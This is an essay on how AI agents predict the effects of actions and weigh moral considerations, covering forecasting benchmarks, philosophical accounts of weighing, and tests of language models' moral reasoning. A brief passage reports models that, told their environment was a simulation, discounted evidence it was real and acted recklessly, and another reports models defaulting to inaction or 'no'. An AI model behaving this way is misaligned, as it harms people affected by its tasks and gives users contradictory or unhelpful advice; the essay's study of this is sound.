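In 2024 Hyungjoo Chae and colleagues found that the leading language models of the time were poor at predicting what an action would do on a web page. They showed each model a page and an action, and asked which of two pages would come next. The models did little better than guessing and much worse than people. Part of the difficulty was a small version of the frame problem, since most of a page stays the same after a click. The researchers therefore trained a model to describe only the important differences between one page and the next, and an agent that used these descriptions chose better actions.

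Those models are now several generations old, and later results are more favourable. *R-WoM* (2025), a study of agents that operate computers, found that language models were good at identifying the immediate result of an action but much less reliable over a whole procedure. Even if each prediction is right 95 per cent of the time, a chain of ten is entirely right only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰), assuming the errors are independent. In the same study, letting the model consult tutorials for the software improved its predictions. Also in 2025, Meta released the Code World Model, a language model trained partly on line-by-line records of what programs do as they run. Developers can thus teach a model about consequences directly, rather than relying on it to learn them from ordinary text.

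A model that can predict an action's result when asked may still not do so before it acts. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested in 2026 cancelled a flight before they looked for another, although people commonly know that other flights may be full. WebDreamer's procedure requires a prediction at every step, whereas an ordinary agent makes one only if its training or instructions lead it to.

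There is some direct evidence that language models prepare for what comes later, even though they produce text one piece at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined the internal activity of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku while it wrote rhyming couplets. The first line of one couplet ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the researchers found activity that represented the word "rabbit", and the line then led up to that word. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted activity for "green", the line ended in "green".

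The model had chosen a rhyme and then picked the earlier words in the line to lead to it. The evidence for this is stronger than a model's own description of its reasoning would be, because the line changed when the researchers changed the model's internal activity. But the rhyme was only a few words away and entirely within the model's own text, so the experiment doesn't show how far ahead a model plans when it acts on a website.

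### Forecasting against people

The most systematic comparison with people is ForecastBench, which covers events in the wider world. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, asks people and AI systems for the probabilities of events that haven't happened yet, so nobody can have memorised the answers. Some questions come from prediction markets and others from databases of figures such as share prices. The human benchmark is a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests.

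The basic measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80 per cent for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and lower scores are better. ForecastBench also adjusts for the difficulty of the questions and converts the adjusted score to a percentage scale. Epoch AI explains that 100 per cent on this scale is perfect and 50 per cent corresponds to an uninformed guess.

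Superforecasters clearly beat the best language models when ForecastBench began in 2024. A later update from the Forecasting Research Institute, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the remaining gap at 0.017 Brier points and projected that it would close in about November 2026. In July 2026, ahead of that projection, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, had moved slightly ahead on the market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events.

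The change was rapid. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) had put the best AI system's score on market questions at 0.059, against 0.039 for the superforecasters. That is roughly the difference between assigning probabilities of 76 and 80 per cent to everything that then happened. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but its general warning that early rankings can shift as more questions resolve still applies.

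The institute acknowledges a further weakness in the comparison with people. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answered different questions. It planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The market questions may also be easier to score well on than they look, because forecasters see the current market price and can stay close to it. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) analysed results up to 11 August and found that no forecaster, including the superforecasters and Cassi's system, had reliably beaten that price.

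Even with these reservations, the results make it hard to argue that machines are much worse than people at predicting events. But the forecaster's actions don't affect most of these events. An agent has to predict what will happen if it cancels the flight or waits, and accurate forecasts of elections and share prices are only indirect evidence that it can.

An agent may also predict an action's effects correctly but still cause harm because it is wrong about where it is acting and assumes that nobody will be affected. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models had been told that their surroundings were a simulation. The models tended to discount evidence that the surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

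## What it is to weigh one consideration against another

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross discussed the case of someone who comes across a serious accident and can help only by breaking a promise to meet a friend on time. It is already clear what will happen either way, so a better forecast would not settle the choice. The person still has to decide how much the promise counts against the injury.

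The word "weighing" suggests a pair of scales and a common unit. Philosophers disagree about how far the comparison holds. Henry Richardson surveys their positions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003), and each position would require a different kind of program.

### Adding, balancing and ruling out

The simplest account comes from consequentialists who care only about welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. A program that followed it would list everyone the choice affects, predict how each option would change their welfare, put those changes on one numerical scale, and choose the option with the highest expected total. If missing the meeting would lower the friend's welfare by 1 unit and prompt help would raise the injured person's by 500, the program would choose to help, for a net gain of 499.

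The hard part of weighing considerations is finding a common scale for them. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that people need one ultimate principle as an "umpire" when considerations conflict. Henry Sidgwick stated the underlying assumption that when two principles conflict, only a third, more general and better supported than either, can settle the conflict rationally. John Rawls rejected this assumption. He thought people could also revise a general principle because it clashes with a particular judgement, and keep adjusting both until they fit together. If he is right, people can decide rationally without a common scale. A program could do this too, but it would have to be able to revise its own weights.

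Some goods are also hard to measure on one scale. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson compares an apple with a holiday in Hawaii. The holiday is worth far more, but nobody can say how many times more, and 1,001 apples are hardly more tempting than 1,000. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues built a program that sorts goods into ranked classes, so that any gain in the holiday's class beats any gain in the apples' class (*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, 2023). Such a ranking can be too rigid. If a program applied it to expected values, it would rank a one-in-a-billion chance of the holiday above a guaranteed thousand apples.

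Ross thought that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and preventing harm. He called each a prima facie duty, which means it settles what to do unless another duty in the same situation overrides it. He wrote that "no general rules" determine which duty is more stringent. People have to judge each case, and a good upbringing prepares them to do it.

To follow Ross, a program would therefore have to consider the whole situation and work out which duty prevails there, rather than look up a fixed ranking of duties. Its verdict would still be a function of the situation, and machine learning can approximate such a function even if nobody can write it down as a short rule. A developer could train a neural network on cases that people of good judgement have already decided, but would first have to decide whose judgement is good, and Ross offers no formula for that.

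Balancing may also require more than one weight for each consideration. Suppose a bystander could save a child from a burning building but would suffer severe burns. Most people think going in is better than staying out, but not required. A program with one weight per consideration can't easily reproduce this judgment. If the child's life weighs more, the bystander must go in, and if the burns weigh more, the bystander must stay out. Both are permissible only if the weights are exactly equal, and then being able to save a small dog too would make going in required.

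The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* describes a solution that builds on the work of Josh Gert. Each reason gets two weights. Its justifying weight measures how well it makes an act permissible, and its requiring weight measures how well it makes the alternatives impermissible. An act is permissible if no alternative's requiring weight exceeds the act's justifying weight. The entry uses these numbers:

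| Act | Reason for it | Justifying weight | Requiring weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay out | Avoid severe burns | 500 | 5 |
| Go in | Save the child | 100 | 100 |

Staying out is permissible because 500 exceeds 100, and going in is permissible because 100 exceeds 5. A computer can store two numbers as easily as one.

Immanuel Kant held that some options are ruled out before any weighing begins. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he asks whether a person's maxim, roughly the intention behind the act, could serve as a law for everyone. One of his examples is a man who borrows money on a false promise to repay it. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the man's plan would fail. Before comparing options, a program that followed Kant would have to state the maxim behind each one, work out what would happen if everyone acted on it,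 and delete the option if the maxim failed.

Stating the maxim is probably the hardest step. If a borrower includes his own name and today's date in his maxim, nobody else could act on it, so it passes the test. The program would need a way to tell which details belong.

The program that Kolker and colleagues built works from a supplied list of forbidden states, such as a state in which someone has been deceived. When the outcome is certain, no benefit outweighs a forbidden state. If deception instead had a large negative score, a large enough benefit would outweigh it, as a benefit of 60 outweighs a penalty of 50.

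Uncertainty makes such rules harder to apply. Almost any act carries some risk of breaking a rule, so a program that forbade every risk could do almost nothing. Its designers could allow risks below, say, 1 per cent. But if they also allow larger risks for larger benefits, the rule starts to work like an ordinary weight. Some people's moral views may already work this way. It seems wrong to kill one innocent person to save two, but many would think it permissible to kill one to save a billion.

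Joseph Raz described rules that exclude reasons instead of options. In his example, Ann has to make an important investment decision at once, but she is tired. Because she is likely to misjudge the investment, she has a reason not to act on her own assessment of it. A program can do something similar by ignoring an input. For example, a booking agent could ignore the commission each airline pays, however large it is.

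### Reasons that change with context

A program that gives each fact a fixed weight always counts that fact in the same direction. Jonathan Dancy argues in *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) that a fact that counts for an act in one setting may count against it in another, a view called holism about reasons. The fact that a statement is a lie is normally a reason not to make it, but in liar's poker, a game of bluffing, it can be a reason to make it, because a player who refuses to lie spoils the game.

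No fixed-weight sum can represent both settings. Let L be 1 if the speaker lies and 0 if not, and let G be 1 during the game and 0 otherwise. A fixed-weight score has the form

score = aL + bG

In ordinary conversation, lying should score lower than telling the truth, so a must be negative. During the game, lying should score higher, so a + b must be greater than b, and a must be positive. No value of a meets both conditions, and changing b does not help because it adds the same amount to both options.

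The problem disappears if the score includes a term for the combination of lying and playing:

score = −5L + 8LG

| Setting | Tell the truth | Lie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary conversation | 0 | −5 |
| Liar's poker | 0 | −5 + 8 = 3 |

Statisticians call such a term an interaction. Neural networks can learn interactions from examples without anyone specifying them, because their layers do more than add up the inputs. Context-dependence alone therefore does not make moral weighing impossible to compute.

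One can also keep the simple sum and describe the facts differently. "Deceives someone who has not agreed to it" can count against a statement in every case, since it excludes poker, where the players have agreed to be deceived. Philosophers do something similar when reasons seem not to add up. Heat and rain may each count against going for a run, but count less together because the rain cools the runner. A common reply is that both matter only because they make running miserable, so the program should measure the misery. The sum is then simpler, but something still has to work out how miserable the run would be or whether the players have agreed. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) argue that the non-linear relations between descriptive facts and values pose considerable challenges for robots on any view about how values compare.

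Dancy draws a more radical conclusion from holism, that there are no defensible moral principles. This view is called particularism. On one version, context matters in so many ways that no finite set of principles could cover them, so no finite program could be right about every case. Several philosophers deny that particularism follows from holism. John Horty, for example, has developed a logic in which reasons are defaults that other facts can defeat, and general principles explain when this happens. Even if particularism is true, it gives no obvious reason to think that people would do better than a machine, because people's brains are also finite and they learn from a limited number of cases.

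The practical difficulty is the number of combinations. Twenty yes-or-no facts make 190 pairs and 1,048,576 complete situations, so training can't cover them all. A model has to generalise from the cases it has seen, and only tests can show whether it has learned the right interactions.

In Aristotle's account of practical wisdom, good judgment depends largely on seeing a situation correctly before weighing anything. A well-brought-up person sees it correctly, whereas a coward overestimates the danger and a rash person underestimates it. The contemporary philosopher John McDowell adds that some considerations have no force at all for a virtuous person. If eating a third doughnut would be gluttonous, the pleasure of eating it is no reason to have it, so a virtuous person doesn't need to weigh that pleasure against anything.

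An engineer who followed Aristotle might have no separate weighing step to program. The system would have to learn from examples and correction which features matter and which to give no weight. This resembles how developers train neural networks. But Aristotle also thought that a person needs good motives to see what is good, and he called skilful reasoning without good motives mere "cleverness". If he is right, good examples are enough only if they also give the system the right aims.

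### Options that no single score can rank

Each program so far ranks the options, or at least sorts them into permissible and impermissible. In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) argues that some options cannot be placed in an ordinary ranking. Her simplest example is a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie, where all that matters is which tastes better to the person choosing.

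1. The pie tastes neither better nor worse than the sorbet.
2. The pie with whipped cream tastes better than the pie without it.
3. The pie with cream does not taste better than the sorbet.
4. If the pie and the sorbet were equally good, anything better than the pie would also be better than the sorbet, which contradicts the third premise.
5. So the pie is neither better than the sorbet, nor worse, nor equally good.

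This is the small-improvement argument, and it also seems to apply to more important choices. Someone torn between a career in law and one in philosophy may still be torn after a law firm slightly raises its salary offer.

A single score can't express this pattern. Two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so if neither dessert scores higher, both must have the same score, say 5. The cream then raises the pie to 5.1, and the program ranks it above the sorbet.

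A partial ordering can leave some pairs of options unranked. One way to build such an ordering is to use a range of weightings instead of one. Suppose each dessert gets one mark for being refreshing and another for being comforting, and a person thinks refreshment should count for between 40 and 60 per cent of the total. A program using this method ranks one dessert above another only if the first scores higher under every weighting in that range.

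| Dessert | Refreshing | Comforting | Score at 40% | Score at 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bowl of sorbet | 8 | 2 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Pie | 2 | 7 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Pie with cream | 2 | 8 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Thimbleful of sorbet | 3 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The pie with cream beats the plain pie on every weighting in the range, but neither pie consistently beats the bowl of sorbet or loses to it. All three beat the thimbleful on every weighting. The program would count two desserts as equal only if they scored the same on every weighting, so it can also distinguish a tie from a hard choice.

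Many systems in use do neither. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes self-driving cars that combine safety, comfort and progress into one cost, using weights that engineers tune until the car drives reliably. The main alternative is Pareto optimisation, which discards an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in one. It would keep both the thimbleful and the plain pie, because the thimbleful is slightly more refreshing. In Wang's example, it can't choose between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, since each offers something the other lacks. It also can't distinguish equal options from ones like the sorbet and the pie.

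Wang concludes that AI agents designed as optimisers can't identify hard choices, but thinks the problem may be solvable and explores a design that uses an ensemble. The range of weightings is another possible remedy, but somebody has to choose the range, and its edges are artificially sharp. In the table, adding cream makes no difference until the pie's mark for comfort passes 11, at which point the pie suddenly becomes better than the sorbet.

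Philosophers also disagree about what the argument shows. Chang thinks the sorbet and the pie stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par. In her view, they are very different but comparable, and in the same neighbourhood of value. Others think one dessert is better but the person doesn't know which. Still others, including John Broome, think it is indeterminate which is better. Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl reject parity partly because of how people use comparative words. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) applies Chang's ideas to AI design but treats the problem as one of vagueness, an explanation Chang rejects.

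The ignorance view would make the engineering easiest, because a program could keep a single score with a margin of error and look for more information to narrow that margin. Chang replies that a person who has just tasted both desserts already has all the information about which tastes better to them. This is persuasive for desserts but less so for careers, because most people don't know how a career would turn out.

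Parity can also leave an agent worse off when it makes a series of choices. Suppose the agent accepts any swap for something that isn't worse than what it has. It can exchange the pie with cream for the sorbet, then the sorbet for the plain pie, and end up with a worse dessert than it started with. This happens because parity is non-transitive. The sorbet is on a par with both pies, but the two pies are not on a par with each other. Laitinen and Sahlgren regard this as a considerable extra challenge for robots. A simple precaution is for the agent to remember what it has given up and refuse anything worse.

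### Settling a choice by commitment

If law and philosophy are on a par as careers, comparing them for longer won't settle the choice. Chang argues in *Hard Choices* that a person can then create a new reason by an act of will. By committing to the financial security of a legal career, someone can make that security count for more, so that law becomes the career they have most reason to choose. This works only when the existing reasons leave the options on a par, so nobody can make murder reasonable by committing to it. A person can also drift into law because it is the easiest path or will please their parents. Chang considers drifting rational too, but thinks people make themselves who they are through their commitments.

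In a later chapter, *Human in the Loop!*, Chang applies this to AI. She proposes that engineers should design machines to recognise hard choices and present them to a person, and she denies that the way such options compare could ever justify a machine in flipping a coin. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she argues that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts people's values, and that acting on such rankings at scale amounts to misalignment. *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, reports her stronger claim that machines can never create reasons by committing.

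The blogger and education researcher Stephen Downes objects that deep learning systems already weigh many complex possibilities, as people do. That is true, but it doesn't answer the small-improvement argument, because a system may consider thousands of factors and still reduce them to one score.

Her view about coin flips is easier to challenge. Wang gives the example of choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday. Lisbon is cheaper, but Barcelona has Gaudí's buildings. A small discount may not settle the choice, yet it seems reasonable just to pick one. Asking a person is also impractical in many settings. A self-driving car has to choose a path many times on each journey, and its passenger can't reflect on every trade-off between comfort and speed.

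A machine might also be able to do something like committing. After picking the sorbet, a program could narrow its range of weightings to 55 to 60 per cent. The sorbet would then beat even the pie with cream, and later choices would follow the same pattern. Michael Bratman explains human commitment partly by intentions that limit what people are willing to reconsider, and a program can have similar limits. Chang could reply that changing a number is not an act of will. The dispute would then be about what willing is, and it could not be settled by observing the program's choices.

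Wang agrees with Chang that people can resolve hard choices by deliberating, but doubts that current agents have the autonomy to do so by changing their own objectives. That autonomy may not be desirable, since an agent that could revise its objectives might stop pursuing its user's.

The most convincing part of Chang's proposal doesn't depend on what machines are. Cherwell reports her view that machines can't exercise the power to commit on our behalf. A human careers adviser can't do that either. If an adviser or a machine secretly resolved every close call, clients would be left with lives they had not chosen.

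### When moral theories disagree

A system's designers may be unsure which of these accounts of morality is right. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, make the problem more manageable by dividing a machine's moral decision into three stages:

1. Evaluation identifies the morally relevant facts and how they count for or against each option.
2. Assessment determines which options are permissible.
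3. Decision selects a permissible option and carries it out. Other considerations, such as efficiency, can play a part here. If no option is permissible, the machine might choose the least objectionable one, ask a person, or wait.

Their example is a program that moderates a social media site. Someone has posted "Napalm Girl", a famous photograph from the Vietnam War that shows a naked child, and the program can remove the post or leave it up. Baum and Slavkovik suppose that evaluation gives these results:

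| Fact about the photograph | Remove | Leave up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It shows a naked child | For | Against |
| It is in the public domain | Neutral | For |
| It is a historical document | Against | For |

If the assessment rule permits any option with at least two facts in its favour, leaving the post up is the only permissible option. If a single fact against an option rules it out, neither option is permissible. The facts are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the rule that the program's designers chose.

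To act under uncertainty between theories, a program can extend expected value by giving each theory a probability and using it to weight that theory's scores. Baum and Slavkovik's formula also covers uncertainty about the facts:

U(a) = Σ Pr(c, v) × v(a, c)

Here, a is an option, c is a possible context, v is a theory's way of scoring options, and Pr(c, v) is the probability that both are correct. The sum runs over every pairing of a context with a theory.

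Suppose the context of the photograph is certain. The program gives 60 per cent probability to a theory that emphasises openness and 40 per cent to one that emphasises dignity, with these illustrative scores:

| Option | Openness (60%) | Dignity (40%) | Weighted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave up | 4 | −8 | 2.4 − 3.2 = −0.8 |
| Remove | −2 | 3 | −1.2 + 1.2 = 0 |

The program removes the post because more is at stake under the dignity theory, even though the more probable theory favours leaving it up. If someone halved the dignity scores, to −4 and 1.5, nothing would change within that theory, just as halving every price in a shop leaves a coat worth the same number of hats. But the totals would become 0.8 for leaving the post up and −0.6 for removing it, which reverses the verdict. The method therefore requires an exchange rate between the theories, which neither theory provides.

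Theories that forbid acts outright are another problem, because they may not score acts at all. If the program represents "forbidden" as minus infinity, a theory with a probability of one in a million can rule out any act. If it uses a finite penalty instead, the prohibition becomes an ordinary weight. Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman tried letting theories vote, but Kolker and colleagues report that the pair had difficulty comparing utilitarian scores with verdicts that an act is simply permissible or impermissible.

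Kolker and colleagues use Hansson's procedure of hypothetical retrospection to avoid adding scores across theories. For each possible outcome of an action, the program checks whether the choice would still be defensible in hindsight. Suppose the choice is between an apple and a coin toss that wins the Hawaiian holiday on heads. Someone who tosses and loses can still defend the choice, because the chance of a holiday was worth far more than an apple, but someone who takes the apple can't defend passing up that chance. The program therefore chooses the toss. If another theory forbids gambling, that gives an objection to the toss. When every action meets some objection, the program chooses the one that is most acceptable across its most probable outcomes. Its designers still have to make a moral choice about whether to treat the theories equally or give one precedence.

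Developers sometimes hope to avoid that choice by asking the public, for example by surveying people about the photograph or training a language model on the answers that human raters prefer. Baum and Slavkovik argue that this only moves the moral choice, because someone still has to decide whose opinions to collect and how to combine them. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions, such as respecting unanimous preferences and not letting one person dictate the result. A majority arguably should also have no say in some decisions. Baum and Slavkovik point out that if a phone's owner wants it to block nude images, letting other users decide which images are acceptable would violate the owner's autonomy.

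## How people and language models weigh considerations in tests

Researchers cannot directly observe how much weight a person or a language model gives to a promise, so they vary the details of a case and check whether the choice changes when it should and stays the same otherwise. People also make mistakes on these tests, so a model's failure means little without a comparison to human results.

### Action and inaction in people

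People tend to judge harm that someone causes by acting as worse than equal harm that someone allows to happen, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. In 1991 Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron described a tennis player who wants an opponent with a cayenne pepper allergy to eat a salad dressing that contains it. In one version he recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing when the opponent orders it. Many participants judged the recommendation worse, although the player's intention and the result were the same in both versions.

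Calling this a "bias" implies it is a mistake, but some philosophers think doing harm is worse than allowing it. That defence is weaker for an experiment that Ilana Ritov and Baron published a year earlier. They asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevented it but sometimes killed children itself. Most people would vaccinate their child only if the vaccine's death rate was well below 9 in 10,000. They preferred the larger risk when it came from doing nothing, even though the same child would bear either risk.

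In 2013 the psychologist Fiery Cushman explained such patterns with the distinction between model-based and model-free choice. In his account, people can judge an act by its predicted results (outcome-based evaluation) or by how acts of that kind have turned out before (action-based evaluation). Keeping quiet doesn't usually hurt people, so action-based evaluation doesn't count against it.

Cushman and colleagues found supporting evidence in 2012. Volunteers carried out pretend attacks that they knew were harmless, such as hitting a fake leg with a hammer. They had a stronger physical stress response than when they watched someone else do it or made similar movements without a pretend victim.

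The best-known example of the pattern comes from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone sacrifices one person. *A moral Turing test*, a study of whether people can recognise a model's moral judgments, notes that people are less willing to push someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley than to sacrifice one person in the standard version. Two versions of GPT-3.5, a model long since superseded, showed the same difference.

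Someone who refuses to push a person to their death to save others may be following a rule against killing, or may just prefer to do nothing. In 2017 Bertram Gawronski and colleagues separated these explanations by writing four versions of each dilemma. A moral norm forbids the action in two versions and requires it in the other two. In each pair, the action does more good than harm in one version and more harm than good in the other.

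The model has three parameters. C is the probability that the consequences determine a person's answer. If they don't, N is the probability that the norm determines it. If neither does, I is the probability that the person chooses inaction. The last column of the table uses illustrative values of C = 0.25, N = 0.4 and I = 0.6.

| Version | Probability of acting | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Norm forbids acting, benefits exceed costs | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.43 |
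| Norm forbids acting, costs exceed benefits | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.18 |
| Norm requires acting, benefits exceed costs | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.73 |
| Norm requires acting, costs exceed benefits | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.48 |

The footbridge case supplies only the top row. Many combinations of parameter values would produce the same 57 per cent of refusals, so a researcher can't tell from this case alone why people refuse. With all four rows, the researcher can calculate each parameter. For example, C is the increase in the probability of acting when the benefits exceed the costs, which is 0.25 whichever norm applies.

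Gawronski and colleagues found that distracting people with a memory task strengthened their preference for inaction but did not make them less sensitive to consequences. In a traditional trolley experiment, this could have looked like less concern for the outcome. Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin objected in 2020 that participants don't always read the four versions as the researchers intended. Someone who expects the action to backfire, for instance, will seem to ignore benefits they don't believe will occur.

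### Grading the reasoning instead of the verdict

Many tests of language models compare the model's verdict with a human one. This is a poor measure of reasoning when careful people disagree about the verdict. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore graded how models reasoned about the 1,000 moral dilemmas in *MoReBench*. In about three-fifths of them, the model advises a person, for example on whether to eat an unappealing meal a friend has cooked. In the rest, an AI system must decide for itself, for example whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

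The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, 64 per cent of whom had doctorates. For each dilemma, one expert wrote a rubric, a list of at least 20 criteria that good reasoning should meet or avoid, and another reviewed it. Together the rubrics contain 23,018 criteria. Each criterion has a weight from +3 for something critically important to −3 for something critically harmful. An answer scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 if it meets every negative criterion and no positive one.

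The language model GPT-oss-120b decided whether each answer met each criterion. It agreed with human graders only moderately well, scoring 76 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed criteria and false credit.

The criteria fall into five groups. Four cover identifying the relevant considerations, avoiding illegal or harmful advice, clarity, and practical help. The other, which the researchers call "logical process", is the closest to weighing. It covers explaining how the considerations interact and making reasonable trade-offs between them.

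Fourteen models satisfied 81 per cent of the criteria on avoiding harm but only 48 per cent of those on logical process. Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied 27 per cent of the logical-process criteria, and Qwen3-235B satisfied 65 per cent. The fourteen models, which also included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1, all date from 2025 and have newer successors.

These percentages describe the reasoning that the models wrote before their final answers. For models such as GPT-5, the researchers could see only a summary of their reasoning, so some of the missing trade-offs may have been in the full text.

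### Whether a complete list shows an ability to weigh

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the low scores mostly reflect how *MoReBench* posed and graded the task. The philosophers were asked to list everything a good analysis should cover, while the models were asked to write an analysis. An analysis that follows one line of argument will omit some considerations, even if its author knows about them. So Zhu and Lazar gave models the philosophers' task on 100 of the dilemmas and measured how much of each human rubric the model's rubric covered.

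| Model | Human rubric covered by the model's rubric (%) | Score for an open-ended answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |

All four models did much better at writing rubrics than analyses. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered slightly more of the human rubrics than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but its analyses scored nearly 18 points lower. Identifying the relevant considerations is evidently not enough to write a good analysis.

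Zhu and Lazar also examined the philosophers' criteria. The philosophers had been told to write criteria that most good answers would meet, whatever their line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas and proposed new wording for those that were too specific, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The two models rewrote 44 per cent of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

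Both models that rewrote the criteria were also among the 13. This doesn't seem to have favoured them, since GPT-5.4 gained 19.6 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 17.3, against an average of 18.4. A greater concern is that the new criteria barely distinguish strong models from weak ones. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Small models may analyse these dilemmas almost as well as large ones, or the rewritten criteria may be so general that almost any competent essay meets them.

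In 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points in 11 models' rubrics that the philosophers' rubrics lacked, and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers' rubrics. The models mostly added advice about how to reason, such as connecting the argument to the conclusion or separating facts from assumptions. They had slightly fewer unmatched points about consequences, harm or benefit than the philosophers did (878 against 917). The philosophers more often mentioned effects on careers and institutions.

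A list of considerations can be complete without showing how much each one counts. In Ross's case of the accident and the broken promise, two advisers could both list the injury, the promise and the friend's disappointment, and still disagree about whether to stop and help. To test how an adviser weighs these, a researcher could make the injury less serious in steps, from a severed artery to a grazed knee, and see when the advice changes.

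Zhu and Lazar think their results show that models can weigh conflicting considerations, but they qualify this claim. Rubrics can't show whether a recommendation follows from the weighing before it. The dilemmas are also tidier than real situations, where people have to notice what matters without being told. And without people's scores on the open-ended task, nobody can say whether 60 per cent is better or worse than how people would do.

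*MoReBench* includes a small human comparison. Experts wrote high-quality analyses, each about 500 words long, of 30 dilemmas. Those that defended one conclusion averaged 0.53 out of 1, and those that defended the opposite conclusion averaged 0.55. The researchers used the similar scores to show that the rubrics don't favour either side. The scores also suggest that a good philosopher with limited space will miss much of what another philosopher's rubric requires, which supports Zhu and Lazar's complaint.

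### Changes that should not affect the choice

Omission bias is one of the few patterns that researchers have measured in people and models with the same dilemmas. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, which are now several generations old.

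The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas where self-interest conflicted with the good of a group. In dilemmas where costs and benefits conflicted with a moral rule, the models usually favoured inaction, and did so more strongly than people.

Cheung and colleagues repeated the finding in a study with 490 people and also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", whatever the question, a bias that people did not share. If a nurse asks whether to report a colleague, and later asks whether to keep quiet about the same colleague, a model that answers "no" both times has given contradictory advice. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models also had both biases in more realistic cases, where people showed neither.

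A model's refusal is even harder to interpret than a person's because models tend to answer "no". If a model answers "no" when asked whether to push someone off the footbridge, it may be giving weight to the rule against killing, favouring inaction, or responding to how the question is worded. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to vary the norm and the consequences, and also reverse the question so that "yes" means not pushing.

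Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, similarly found that models' moral choices changed when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They conclude that earlier findings about how well models agree with people cannot be upheld, because the presentation of the options had distorted the answers.

In some experiments, irrelevant events affect people too. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less helpful, though critics question the validity of such studies. To look for a similar effect in models, the researchers put a short story before each moral question. The stories were unpleasant (about a foul smell, for example), neutral (getting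 ready for work) or pleasant (a picnic). The moral scenario then began with the word "Later" to show that the story was over.

One set of scenarios contained 687 easy choices, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. The researchers calculated the probability that a model would choose the action that follows a moral rule:

probability of following the rule = p(follow) ÷ (p(follow) + p(violate))

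If a model gives a probability of 0.6 to helping, 0.2 to ignoring the victim and the rest to unusable answers, the probability of helping among usable answers is 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. The researchers presented the options in both orders and averaged the results, which reduces the effect of the options' order.

Unpleasant stories lowered this probability in all four models tested. The drop was largest in Llama 3.2 3B, averaging more than 30 percentage points, but neutral and pleasant stories also lowered the probability in that model. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered it by at most slightly more than 10 points in any model. Most of Llama's drop therefore seems to come from the extra text before the question rather than from the smell.

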